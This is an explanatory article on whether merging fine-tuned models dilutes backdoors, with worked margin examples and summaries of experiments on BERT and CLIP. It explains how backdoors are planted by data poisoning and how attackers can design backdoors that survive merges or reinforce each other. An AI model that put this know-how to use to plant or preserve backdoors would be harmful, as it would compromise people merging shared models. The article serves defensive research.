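# Model merging as a defence against backdoors, and merge algorithms built to resist them

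## What are model merging and backdoors, and who is defending against what?

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the millions or billions of numbers a network learns in training. The models usually come from different people, each of whom has trained a copy of the same general-purpose network for a particular job, such as sorting film reviews or recognising traffic signs. Adding or averaging their weights produces a single model of the same size, with little or no further training. The practice is common among people who share models online. According to *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), merges made up roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM leaderboard, a public ranking of language models on the hosting site Hugging Face.

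A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, sentence, style or image patch. For example, a film-review classifier with a backdoor might sort most reviews correctly but label any review that contains a certain odd word as negative.

People merge models they have downloaded from strangers, and any of those models could contain a backdoor. In some experiments, merging a backdoored model with others weakened or removed the backdoor, which would make merging a defence that takes very little extra work. In others, the backdoor survived or spread to tasks whose own models were clean. The experiments differ in which models the researchers merged, how they combined them and what they counted as success, so these details matter when comparing the results.

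### Why the models need a common base

Nearly all merging involves models that have gone through two rounds of training. First, a company or laboratory trains a large network, called the base model, on a great deal of general data. Then someone else fine-tunes it, which means training its weights a little longer on a smaller dataset for one task. Popular base models are fine-tuned many times. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, counted over 3,000 models on Hugging Face that came from the same version of BERT, a widely used language model.

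Merging combines each weight in one model with the weight in the same position in another, so the models need the same architecture, with the same layers of the same sizes. That is not enough, however, because the neurons within a layer have no natural order. Swapping two neurons, along with the matching inputs of the next layer, moves the weights without changing what the network computes. As Crisostomi explains, a network whose hidden layers have widths $d_1, \ldots, d_L$ has $\prod_\ell d_\ell!$ such rearrangements. A single layer of ten neurons has more than 3.6 million. Two networks trained from different random starting points will generally end up with different arrangements, so averaging them mixes unrelated neurons.

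Fine-tuning from a common base mostly avoids this, since the base model's training has already fixed which neuron does what. One way to check is to walk in a straight line from one model's weights, $\theta_A$, to the other's, $\theta_B$, and see how bad the models along the way become. The loss barrier is the highest loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the training measure of error) on that line, minus the average loss at its two ends:

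$$\max_{t \in [0,1]} \mathcal{L}\big((1-t)\theta_A + t\,\theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_A) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big)$$

If the barrier is near zero, any mixture of the two models works about as well as the originals. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found that models fine-tuned separately from one base often appear to lie in a single low-error basin, where such mixtures work well. They warn that a high learning rate, meaning large steps during fine-tuning, can still move a model into a different basin. Some methods reorder the neurons of unrelated networks before merging them, but the merging rules below assume a common base.

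### Task vectors and merging rules

If every model started from the same base, then whatever each one learned in fine-tuning is the difference between its weights and the base model's. Ilharco and colleagues named this difference the task vector. For a model with weights $\theta_i$ and a base with weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$, it is

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

Adding the whole of $\tau_i$ to the base gives back the fine-tuned model. Adding half of it gives a model halfway between the two. A merge adds several task vectors at once, each multiplied by a merging coefficient $\lambda_i$, which is the form that *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) uses:

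$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

Merging rules differ in how they set the coefficients, and in whether they alter the task vectors before adding them.

Weight averaging takes the arithmetic mean of the models' weights. With $n$ models this is the same as setting every coefficient to $1/n$, because $\theta_{\text{base}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}})$ simplifies to $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \theta_i$.

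Task arithmetic, from Ilharco and colleagues, multiplies all the task vectors by one coefficient. They found that values between 0.3 and 0.5 were close to the best in many cases, but advised tuning the coefficient on held-out data where possible. Most later work fixes it at 0.3 however many models are merged. In a merge of eight models, weight averaging keeps an eighth (0.125) of each model's changes, while task arithmetic at 0.3 keeps more than twice as much.

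*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) cleans up task vectors before combining them, because they can interfere with one another. It keeps only the largest changes in each task vector (typically the top 20%) and resets the rest to zero. For each weight, it then checks whether the remaining changes add up to an increase or a decrease, and averages only the changes in that direction.

Fisher merging averages the weights of several models, using a separate coefficient for each weight in each model. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, set the coefficients by Fisher information, which is roughly how much a model's predictions would shift if that weight moved slightly. Each model therefore counts more in the average for the weights its own predictions depend on.

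*Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models* (2022) introduced RegMean, which merges models one linear layer at a time. It uses least squares to find the merged layer whose outputs are as close as possible to those of each original model on that model's own data. If $X_i$ holds the inputs that reach the layer in model $i$, and $\theta_i$ holds the layer's weights in that model, the merged weights are $\big(\sum_i X_i^\top X_i\big)^{-1}\sum_i X_i^\top X_i\,\theta_i$.

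*AdaMerging* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) learns the merging coefficients, either one per task vector or one per layer of each task vector, by making the merged model's predictions on unlabelled test inputs as confident as possible. On eight image tasks it reached 80.1% average accuracy, against 69.1% for task arithmetic and 72.9% for TIES, both at their best coefficient of 0.3. Training one model on all eight tasks together gave 88.9%.

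The rules also differ in what they require, so someone who has only downloaded models can't use all of them. Weight averaging needs only the weights, as do task arithmetic and TIES with a standard coefficient. Fisher merging needs examples from each model's training data. RegMean needs statistics computed from such data, despite the "dataless" in its paper's title, and AdaMerging needs unlabelled test inputs.

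### One task or several

A single-task merge combines models fine-tuned for the same task. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, 72 times on the ImageNet image-recognition dataset with different training settings. The best single model reached 80.38% accuracy. Averaging all 72 gave 79.97%, and averaging only those that helped on held-out data gave 81.03%. Every model could already perform the task, so dividing each one's changes by the number of models lowered accuracy only slightly.

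A multi-task merge combines models fine-tuned for different tasks, aiming for one model that can do them all. Plain averaging hurts performance much more here, because a skill may come from only one model, and averaging shrinks that model's changes as more models are added. In an eight-task comparison by Yadav and colleagues, the separate image models averaged 90.5% on their own tasks. Merging them by weight averaging gave 65.8%, and TIES with tuned settings gave 73.6%. People who merge for many skills therefore have good reason to prefer rules that keep more of each task vector. This matters for security because a backdoored model's task vector contains both its useful skill and its backdoor.

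Models for different tasks often have different output layers, since one model may sort inputs into two categories and another into forty. Matena and Raffel merge only the shared body of the network and leave each task's output layer unchanged. Studies that use CLIP mostly avoid the problem, because CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. These studies usually fine-tune and merge only the half of the model that processes images, leaving the half that processes text unchanged.

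### How a backdoor gets in, and how to measure it

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, distinguish two ways of putting a backdoor into a model. An attacker can poison the training data by adding the trigger to some examples and changing their labels to the answer the attacker wants. The model then learns the link between trigger and answer along with everything else. Alternatively, the attacker can edit a finished model's weights directly so that it responds to a trigger. The person who publishes a backdoored model need not be the attacker, or even know about the backdoor, because anyone who trains on a poisoned public dataset can pass one on by accident.

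An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning a small share of the training data. Arora and colleagues mostly poisoned 20% of the training examples, but they also tried 1% on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. That is about 670 sentences out of 67,000. With a trigger made of swapped synonyms, the resulting model still gave the attacker's answer on 81.2% of triggered inputs.

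The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which a model gives the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without a trigger. A competent attacker keeps clean accuracy high because people won't use a model that performs poorly. Arora and colleagues built backdoored SST-2 models with five kinds of trigger at a 20% poisoning rate. ASR ranged from 81.5% to 100%, but clean accuracy stayed between 91.9% and 92.8%, so testing on ordinary inputs would not have revealed the backdoors.

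Even a model with no backdoor can have an ASR above zero. One of the five triggers was a sentence structure. The attacker rewrites a sentence to fit a fixed grammatical template, and the backdoored model labels it negative. To measure ASR, the experimenters rewrite positive sentences this way and count how many the model labels negative. The backdoored model got about 957 of every 1,000 wrong, and after a merge the figure was 192, an ASR of 19.2%. But a model that had never been backdoored got 168 wrong, presumably because the rewriting makes some sentences clumsy or ambiguous. The merge therefore reduced the errors above that baseline from 789 to 24 per 1,000, so an ASR of about 20% is, in this case, close to what complete removal would give.

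The ASR of a model that was never backdoored is the clean-model baseline, the lowest ASR a defence can realistically reach. It varies so much that an ASR reported without it is hard to interpret. For the same sort of trigger, Arora and colleagues measured a baseline of 4.0% on AG News, a set of news stories in four categories, and 58.3% on OLID, where the task is to spot offensive language and the attacker wants "not offensive". The OLID baseline is perhaps so high because paraphrasing an insult tends to remove the insult. An ASR of 20% would mean a live backdoor on AG News but is only about a third of the clean baseline on OLID. The baseline also depends on the test inputs. If they include triggered images that really do belong to the attacker's chosen class, even a flawless classifier of ten equally common classes scores 10%.

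### The cleaner and the collector

Two different people might hope that merging protects them, and their situations have less in common than the shared technique suggests.

One defender, the cleaner, has a particular model, perhaps already in use, and has learned or suspects that it contains a backdoor. Arora and colleagues study this case. The cleaner knows what task the model performs, but not the trigger, the training data or the method of attack. This rules out several other defences, because some filter the training data and others need examples known to be clean. The cleaner can instead download other models with the same task and architecture and make a single-task merge. Arora and colleagues allow these other models to have backdoors of their own, provided the triggers are different.

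That allowance matters because a defender who had a helper model known to be clean, and just as good at the task, could use it and discard the suspect model. Merging is worth the trouble mainly when no single model in the pool can be trusted, or when the suspect model has something the others lack.

A collector wants one model with many skills, so they download a specialist model for each skill and merge them into a multi-task model. Security is a secondary concern. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of this scenario. In the first, the specialists come from an open platform where an attacker has published a highly accurate model with a backdoor. In the second, several companies pool models trained on private data, and one of them contributes a backdoored model.

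The collector knows less than the cleaner. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a defender who has only the models' weights and doesn't know whether any of them has a backdoor, let alone which one or where in its weights. Like the cleaner, the collector lacks the trigger and the training data, but may have some unlabelled inputs for each task. The collector also can't shrink a suspect model's contribution to almost nothing, since that model may be the only source of its skill. The collector has more to protect, too, because the attacker may target either the task the bad model was trained for or a task that came from somebody else's clean model. The attacker may also have built the backdoor with merging in mind.

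Neither the cleaner nor the collector can measure the attack success rate (ASR), because doing so requires the trigger. Experimenters have the trigger because they planted the backdoor themselves. A cleaner or collector who follows a published recipe can test the merged model's clean accuracy, but must rely on experiments on other models for evidence that merging removes the backdoor.

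## Why would merging weaken a backdoor?

In a single-task merge, every model has learned the task, but perhaps only one has learned the backdoor. Averaging their weights keeps what the models share and shrinks what only one of them has. Arora and colleagues gave roughly this explanation for their own results, describing the backdoor as a minority pattern in the merged model. They based it on experiments and called for a theory to support it. Other work on merged networks supplies part of that theory, including some conditions under which the explanation fails.

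### The backdoor vector

Suppose someone fine-tunes two copies of a base model for the same task, one on clean data and one on poisoned data. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, gave the name backdoor vector to the difference between the two sets of weights:

$$v = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}$$

The backdoored model's task vector then splits into two parts:

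$$\theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{base}} = (\theta_{\text{clean}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) + v$$

The first part is an ordinary task vector, which holds the useful skill, and the second holds the backdoor. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split to analyse defences.

In practice the split is not quite exact, because two fine-tuning runs for the same task end at different weights even when neither involves a backdoor. Pawlak and colleagues compared task vectors from such runs and found cosine similarities between 0.54 and 0.56, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. A backdoor vector therefore also contains some ordinary variation between runs.

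Now take $n$ models for the same task, of which only the first has a backdoor. Let $\theta_1$ be the weights that the first model would have had without it. Weight averaging gives

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{n}\big((\theta_1 + v) + \theta_2 + \cdots + \theta_n\big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i + \frac{v}{n}$$

The merged model is an average of $n$ clean models plus $1/n$ of the backdoor vector. An average of clean models for one task usually performs about as well as the individual models, so the merged model keeps the skill. The backdoor vector shrinks to half its size in a merge of two models and to a tenth in a merge of ten. Other merging rules replace $1/n$ with their own coefficient. Task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.3, for example, keeps three tenths of the backdoor vector regardless of the number of models.

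Pawlak and colleagues added larger and larger multiples of a backdoor vector to a clean CLIP image classifier. The attack success rate (ASR) rose sharply with the multiple, but accuracy on ordinary images stayed stable. Clean accuracy therefore doesn't show how much of a backdoor vector is left after a merge.

### Why ASR does not shrink in proportion

A classifier gives each possible label a score and outputs the label with the highest score. On a triggered input, the attack succeeds if the attacker's label scores higher than the correct label, whether by 0.1 or by 12. A merge can therefore remove most of a backdoor's effect on the scores without changing the output, and a small further reduction can then change it.

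The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements. Assume for now that averaging the models' weights also averages their margins. The backdoored model has a margin of +12 on some triggered input, and each clean model has a margin of −4, meaning that it prefers the correct label. With $n$ models the merged margin is

$$\frac{12 - 4(n-1)}{n}$$

The first column of results below shows this case. The other two change one number each.

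| Models averaged | Backdoored +12, clean −4 | Backdoored +12, clean −1 | Backdoored +20, clean −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4.0 | +5.5 | +8.0 |
| 3 | +1.3 | +3.3 | +4.0 |
| 4 | 0 | +2.3 | +2.0 |
| 5 | −0.8 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 6 | −1.3 | +1.2 | 0 |
| 13 | −2.8 | 0 | −2.2 |

In the first case the backdoor vector raises the margin by 16 points, from −4 to +12. A third of that is 5.3 points, which still outweighs the −4, so the attack works in a merge of three models. A fifth is only 3.2 points, so the attack fails in a merge of five. If every triggered input had these margins, the ASR would be 100% with three models and 0% with five. Real test inputs have different margins, which cross zero at different points, so the ASR falls more gradually.

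The second case could be a lukewarm film review that clean models only just label as positive. Each clean model lowers the average much less, so it takes thirteen models to reach a tie. If the clean models already prefer the attacker's label, adding more of them won't help. This is why Arora and colleagues found that ASR stopped falling at about the clean-model baseline. A trigger that exploits a weakness already in the base model, known as an inherent trigger, also raises the clean models' margins.

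A more strongly trained backdoor, as in the third case, takes six models to reach a tie instead of four. Arora and colleagues saw something similar when they varied training length. A backdoored model trained for nine passes through its data kept an ASR of 67.3% after merging with a clean model trained for three, well above their other combinations.

In general, if the backdoored model's margin is $M$ and each clean model's is $-c$, the tie occurs at $1 + M/c$ models. A defender without the trigger knows neither $M$ nor $c$, so they can't use this formula to work out how many models to download.

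The merging rule also matters. Suppose a merge keeps 0.3 of the backdoor vector from the first case, as task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.3 does, and the rest of the merged model still has a margin of −4. The total is $-4 + 0.3 \times 16 = +0.8$, so the attack succeeds however many models are merged, whereas weight averaging would stop it with five models.

Multi-task merges have a further disadvantage. In the example, the clean models dilute the backdoor vector and also push a triggered input towards its correct label, because each has learned to prefer that label. Models fine-tuned for other tasks have not had this training. Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of only 0.042 between task vectors for different tasks, so these models probably add little to the push towards the correct label. That push would then come mainly from the base model and whatever remains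 of the backdoored model's own skill. A multi-task merge may therefore be closer to the second case than the first.

### Does averaging weights really average the scores?

The example assumes that a network's scores change in proportion to its weights. Neural networks are not linear in this way, so the assumption needs evidence.

Zhang and colleagues put ordinary backdoors into CLIP classifiers and merged these classifiers with clean models, varying only the coefficient on the backdoored model's task vector. They plotted the features of triggered images, which are the numbers that CLIP's image half produces before comparing an image with the class names. At a coefficient of 1, the features formed a tight cluster that the model assigned to the attacker's class. At 0, where nothing of the backdoored model was left, they scattered according to what the images actually showed. The features moved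 gradually between these positions as the coefficient changed. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ordinary backdoors fail in merges, with ASRs below 20% in their tests, because merging rules use small coefficients.

The features did not move in a perfectly straight line. With a trigger designed to work at both ends of the range, some images still left the attacker's class in the middle, for example at a coefficient of 0.3. A curved path is a more likely reason than a non-linear boundary around the class, which is Zhang and colleagues' explanation. CLIP chooses the class name whose vector has the largest inner product with the image's features. If it chooses the attacker's class at two points, it also chooses that class everywhere on the straight line between them. Features that left the class must therefore have strayed from that line.

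Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, measured how close to linear such behaviour is. They compared two ways of mixing models fine-tuned from one base. One mixes the weights and runs the resulting model. The other runs both models and mixes their features. They found that the two give nearly the same result at each layer, even when the models' tasks differ, and named this Cross-Task Linearity. If $f^{(\ell)}(\theta)$ stands for the features at layer $\ell$ of a model with weights $\theta$, then for any share $\alpha$ between 0 and 1

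$$f^{(\ell)}\big(\alpha\theta_i + (1-\alpha)\theta_j\big) \approx \alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_i) + (1-\alpha) f^{(\ell)}(\theta_j)$$

Zhou and colleagues checked that the two sides pointed in nearly the same direction and had nearly the same length. They also checked that the original models' features differed, since the result would otherwise be trivial. It held in small image networks, CLIP and the language model T5.

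The same approximation works for averages of many models. Zhou and colleagues tested it on five CLIP models fine-tuned for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on ten fine-tuned for ImageNet. They also proved that it follows from the two-model case, assuming that if models A and B satisfy Cross-Task Linearity, and B and C do, then A and C do too. At the last layer the features are the scores, so averaging the models' weights is roughly the same as running all the models and averaging their scores, as the example assumed.

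However, Zhou and colleagues used ordinary test inputs. Triggered inputs are a harder test because a backdoored model and a clean one produce such different outputs for them. The plots by Zhang and colleagues partly fill this gap, but they show the pattern without measuring the approximation's accuracy.

The evidence is also weaker for task arithmetic than for weight averaging. When eight task vectors are each scaled by 0.3 and merged, the coefficients add up to 2.4, so the merged model doesn't lie between the original models and the equation doesn't directly apply. Zhou and colleagues extend their result to such merges, but in this case the extension requires features to stay nearly linear when each task vector is stretched to 2.7 times its length.

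### When the approximation becomes unreliable

Zhou and colleagues also derived a limit on how far the two sides of the equation can differ. Zhu and colleagues later proved a version that takes account of the whole straight line between the two models. Let $\theta_{\text{mix}}$ be the mixed weights and $f_{\text{mix}}$ the mixed features, so that Cross-Task Linearity reads $f(\theta_{\text{mix}}) \approx f_{\text{mix}}$. If $\kappa$ is the greatest curvature of $f$ along that line, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights change, then

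$$\big\|f(\theta_{\text{mix}}) - f_{\text{mix}}\big\| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\|\theta_i - \theta_j\|^2$$

The bound loosens when the two models' weights are far apart, when the network's output curves sharply between them, or when the mix is close to half and half. Doubling the distance between the weights makes the bound four times as large.

A merge of $n$ models, one of them backdoored, can be treated as a mix of the backdoored model, with share $\alpha = 1/n$, and the average of the clean models. The factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is 0.25 for a merge of two models, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. If distance and curvature stay the same, the linear approximation is therefore least certain for the smallest merges, which also retain the most of the backdoor vector.

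If the bound is loose, the merged model's scores could be further from the average in either direction, so merging doesn't necessarily fail. But the bound is less reassuring for a strongly trained backdoor, because longer or more aggressive fine-tuning tends to move a model further from the clean ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested their formula on ResNet-20, a small image network, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with different settings. They applied the formula to the loss instead of the features. It accounted for about 90% of the variation in how far the merged models departed from linearity, compared with 78% for curvature alone and 84% for distance alone. This is good support for the formula, but the test used only one network, and it had no backdoor.

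The amount of training the base model has had also matters. When Zhou and colleagues varied it from 0 to 20 passes through the data, the approximation improved with more training. The length of fine-tuning and the similarity between the fine-tuning tasks had less effect. Pawlak and colleagues note that their own work assumes task vectors add linearly, which they say depends on the model's size and on how much training the base model has had.

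Cross-Task Linearity is a claim about what happens between models that share a base, and it is looser than the claim that a fine-tuned network is a linear function of its weights. Zhou and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which exact linear approximations around the base model performed noticeably worse than the fine-tuned models they replaced.

### Several backdoors in one merge

If a merge contains several backdoored models and model $i$ has backdoor vector $v_i$, weight averaging gives the average of the clean counterparts plus $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i$, so each backdoor vector still shrinks to $1/n$ of its size. On an input with the first model's trigger, the other models behave like clean ones as long as their own backdoors don't respond to that trigger. Merging five models with unrelated backdoors could therefore give the −0.8 margin from the first case on each of the five triggers.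 Consistent with this, Arora and colleagues found that merging five differently backdoored models, with no clean model among them, lowered the ASR of all five attacks.

Merging gives less protection against a backdoor that several of the models share. If two of the five have the same one, the merged margin on its trigger is $(2 \times 12 - 3 \times 4)/5 = +2.4$, and the attack succeeds. If all five have it, the margin stays at +12. Models could share a backdoor without attackers coordinating, if several people fine-tuned on the same poisoned public dataset.

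Backdoors can also be similar without being identical. Suppose $n$ backdoor vectors have equal lengths and each pair has cosine similarity $s$. After averaging, the share of each vector that remains along its own direction is

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)s}{n}$$

If five backdoor vectors are unrelated, a fifth of each remains after merging. Pawlak and colleagues measured similarities of 0.39 to 0.47 between backdoor vectors from BadNets, a standard attack that uses a fixed image patch. At 0.39, about half of each vector would remain in a merge of five. The similarities were 0.60 to 0.72 for the attack that Zhang and colleagues designed for merging. These figures may overstate how much the backdoors themselves have in common, because two backdoor vectors calculated from the same clean model also share that model's peculiarities. Geometric similarity also doesn't show by itself that one backdoor will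 respond to another's trigger.

Pawlak and colleagues tested that more directly. They added two backdoor vectors to a clean CLIP model, scaled each by different amounts, and measured how the second affected the ASR of the first one's trigger. They call this effect backdoor transfer, which is positive if the second vector raises the ASR and negative if it lowers it. Clean task vectors can have negative transfer, which is another way of describing dilution.

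Transfer between backdoors was often positive. It was strong when the two triggers came from different random starts of the same optimisation procedure, and when the patches sat in different corners of the image. It was weaker when the attacks had different target classes or the models were for different tasks. An attacker who uploads several models could therefore make their backdoors reinforce one another without using identical triggers.

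The effect was not always mutual. Adding a small amount of a BadNets vector raised the ASR of the attack designed for merging, but the reverse did not happen. Backdoors with smaller patches also strengthened those with larger patches more than the reverse. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this asymmetry. Because one attack's vector could strengthen a different attack, Pawlak and colleagues tried subtracting a known backdoor vector as a defence.

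These experiments are consistent with the results of Arora and colleagues, whose five text triggers worked in different ways, including rare words, an inserted sentence, a sentence structure and swapped synonyms. Pawlak and colleagues studied small image patches, many of them optimised against the same base model, so their backdoors had more in common. The number of models in a merge is therefore only a rough guide to how much it will weaken a backdoor. Ten models whose backdoors respond to one another's triggers may offer less protection than three that have only the task in common.

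## How much of a backdoor did averaging remove in the first experiments?

Before Arora and colleagues averaged whole models in 2024, other researchers had repaired backdoored models by mixing weights. Two of these earlier methods needed clean data and further training, which plain averaging does not require.

### Two earlier methods

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, started with two backdoored image classifiers and a small set of clean images. Both classifiers had learned the same backdoor from the same poisoned data, so averaging them would not have diluted it. Instead, Zhao and colleagues joined them by a curved path through the space of possible weights. If the two models have weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and $\phi$ is a third set of weights that sets the shape of the curve, the model at point $t$ on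 the path has weights

$$(1-t)^2\,\theta_A + 2t(1-t)\,\phi + t^2\,\theta_B$$

They trained only $\phi$, using the clean images, so that models all along the path would classify well. They then picked a model from the path, usually near one end.

With 2,500 clean images from CIFAR-10, the model at $t = 0.1$ had 88% clean accuracy and an ASR of 1.1%, compared with at least 98% for each of the two original models. With only 50 clean images, the ASR was 2.5%, but clean accuracy fell to 63%.

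At $t = 0.1$ the formula gives a weight of 81% to the first backdoored model, 18% to $\phi$ and 1% to the second backdoored model. With so little of the second model in the average, the repair must come mainly from training $\phi$. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 2,500 images did nearly as well, with 84% accuracy and an ASR of 1.5%. The path had a clearer advantage on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With 250 clean images, both methods reached 89% accuracy, but fine-tuning left an ASR of 63% and the path left 4.3%.

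*Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) used the base model as the clean partner, because a defender can usually download it from a trusted source even when the fine-tuned model comes from a stranger. The method reset a random selection of the backdoored model's weights to their values in the base model, then fine-tuned the result on 64 clean examples. In one SST-2 test, keeping about a fifth of the fine-tuned weights gave the best results.

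Keeping a random fifth of the weights shrinks the task vector to a fifth of its size on average. This weakens the useful skill along with the backdoor, so accuracy dropped sharply without the fine-tuning step. The full method also reset the entries for 200 suspicious words in the model's vocabulary. Over seven attacks on SST-2, it lowered the average ASR from 100% to 16.6% and accuracy by about two points. Fine-tuning on the 64 examples without mixing left every attack's ASR at 100%.

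The method worked poorly on harder tasks such as QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. One backdoor still had an ASR of 86.0% after treatment with 64 clean examples. With 512 examples the ASR fell to 21.9%, but accuracy had dropped from 90.5% to 80.3%.

Arora and colleagues said they were the first to propose sanitising backdoored models by merging, and they cited neither of these papers. That claim is too broad, since both earlier methods combine the weights of two models to remove a backdoor. Zhao and colleagues named their code "model-sanitization". The 2024 work seems to be new in averaging complete fine-tuned models with no clean data and no further training.

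### The merges on SST-2

For their main experiments, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for three passes through each dataset. They made one clean model and five backdoored ones. Each backdoored model had a different kind of trigger and 20% of its training data poisoned. They then merged the models by weight averaging. The table gives the ASR, in percent, on the film-review dataset SST-2. BadNet is a text version of the image attack BadNets, and BITE uses several words that the poisoned data links to the attacker's label.

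| Trigger | No defence | Merged with one clean model | Five backdoored models merged | Five backdoored and one clean | Clean-model baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words (BadNet) | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Swapped synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Label-linked words (BITE) | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

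Averaging the backdoored model with one clean model halves the backdoor vector, but the attacks still worked on 34.7% to 66.1% of triggered inputs. Merging all six models reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to between 3.9% and 47.5%, compared with 3.8% to 41.4% for clean models. BITE had the highest remaining ASR, but most of it was the clean-model baseline. The synonym-swapping attack kept more of its effect, with an ASR 10.5 points above the baseline. Clean accuracy stayed at about 93% in every merge.

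Arora and colleagues point out that merging five backdoored models worked better than merging one backdoored model with a clean one. This is encouraging for a defender who can't tell which models are clean. However, the first merge also used five models rather than two, so each backdoor vector shrank to a fifth of its size instead of half. They didn't merge one backdoored model with four clean SST-2 models, so the experiment can't show whether backdoored partners are as useful as clean ones.

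All five attacks had the same target label, "negative". If anything, this made the test harder, since Pawlak and colleagues later found that image backdoors reinforce each other more when they share a target class.

### Four datasets and a strong rival

Arora and colleagues repeated the six-model merge on OLID (offensive language), AG News (news topics) and QNLI. They also compared merging with four other defences, including ABL and Z-Defense, which need the training data, and ONION, which uses a separate language model to delete words that look out of place. Averaged over all the datasets and attacks, ABL left an ASR of 60%, Z-Defense 43% and ONION 79%, compared with 25.7% for merging.

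The fourth, DAN, was a much stronger competitor. It rejects an incoming input if the model's internal features for that input differ too much from those for clean examples. The next table gives the average ASR over the five attacks, in percent.

| Dataset | No defence | DAN | Six-model merge | Clean-model baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.0 | 29.4 | 23.1 | 18.4 |
| OLID | 96.8 | 27.2 | 50.5 | 42.4 |
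| AG News | 91.0 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| QNLI | 98.9 | 3.2 | 26.5 | 15.4 |
| Average | 95.4 | 19.8 | 25.7 | 19.6 |

The abstract reports that merging reduces ASR by about 75% on average, which is roughly right. That figure arguably understates the effect, because no merge could be expected to bring ASR much below the clean-model baseline. Merging removed 69.7 of the 75.9 points between the undefended models and that baseline, or 92%.

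Averaging was least effective on QNLI, where some backdoors clearly survived in part. The inserted-sentence attack still had an attack success rate of 28.9%, against a baseline of 11.7%, and the synonym-swapping attack had 31.5%, against 14.0%.

The abstract's other claim, that merging "consistently outperforms recent advanced baselines", doesn't match these figures. DAN had the lower ASR in 12 of the 20 combinations of dataset and attack, and the lower average. The main text says that merging came close behind DAN on OLID and QNLI, but the gap was 23.3 points on each. Merging was more dependable in that DAN sometimes failed badly. Against BITE, DAN left an ASR of 79.9% on SST-2 and 74.9% on AG News, where merging left only 3.9%.

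The two defences are also hard to compare on ASR alone. A merged model has to label every input, so it makes the same kinds of mistake as a clean model. DAN can reject an input, which is how it reached 0% on two OLID attacks where the clean-model baselines were 39.3% and 58.3%. But it also rejects some harmless inputs, and its clean accuracy was one to two points below that of merging.

DAN as originally published doesn't require the defender to know exactly how many inputs are poisoned, although Arora and colleagues said it did and called it impractical for that reason. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) sets the rejection threshold so that DAN wrongly refuses 5% of a small clean validation set. The defender must have such a set and know which label to protect. In Chen, Yang and colleagues' own tests on SST-2, DAN let through an average of 0.5% of the poisoned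 inputs. A defender who has some clean examples but can't find suitable models to merge might reasonably prefer DAN.

### Partners trained on other data

A defender often knows what task a downloaded model performs but not which dataset it was trained on. To test this case, Arora and colleagues merged each backdoored SST-2 model with clean models trained on reviews from IMDB (films), Yelp (businesses) and Amazon (products). The table shows the ASR, in percent, for three of the five attacks.

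| Clean partners | Share of backdoor vector left | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Swapped synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1/2 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 89.9 |
| Yelp | 1/2 | 84.8 | 72.9 | 82.3 |
| Amazon | 1/2 | 78.0 | 23.9 | 68.8 |
| IMDB and Yelp | 1/3 | 53.8 | 30.5 | 62.0 |
| IMDB and Amazon | 1/3 | 45.8 | 10.5 | 49.0 |
| Yelp and Amazon | 1/3 | 22.3 | 6.2 | 44.7 |
| All three | 1/4 | 13.1 | 5.1 | 36.9 |

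Merging with the IMDB model alone gave almost no protection. The rare-word attack still worked 99.5% of the time, compared with 59.3% for a clean SST-2 partner, although both partners halved the backdoor vector. The choice of partner can therefore matter as much as the amount of dilution. The IMDB model probably pushed triggered SST-2 sentences less firmly towards their correct label, even though both datasets consist of film reviews.

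Merging with all three partners gave much better protection. The rare-word ASR was 13.1%, nearly the same as the 12.7% from the six-model merge on SST-2, even though this merge used only four models. The merged models' clean accuracy was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than that of the backdoored models.

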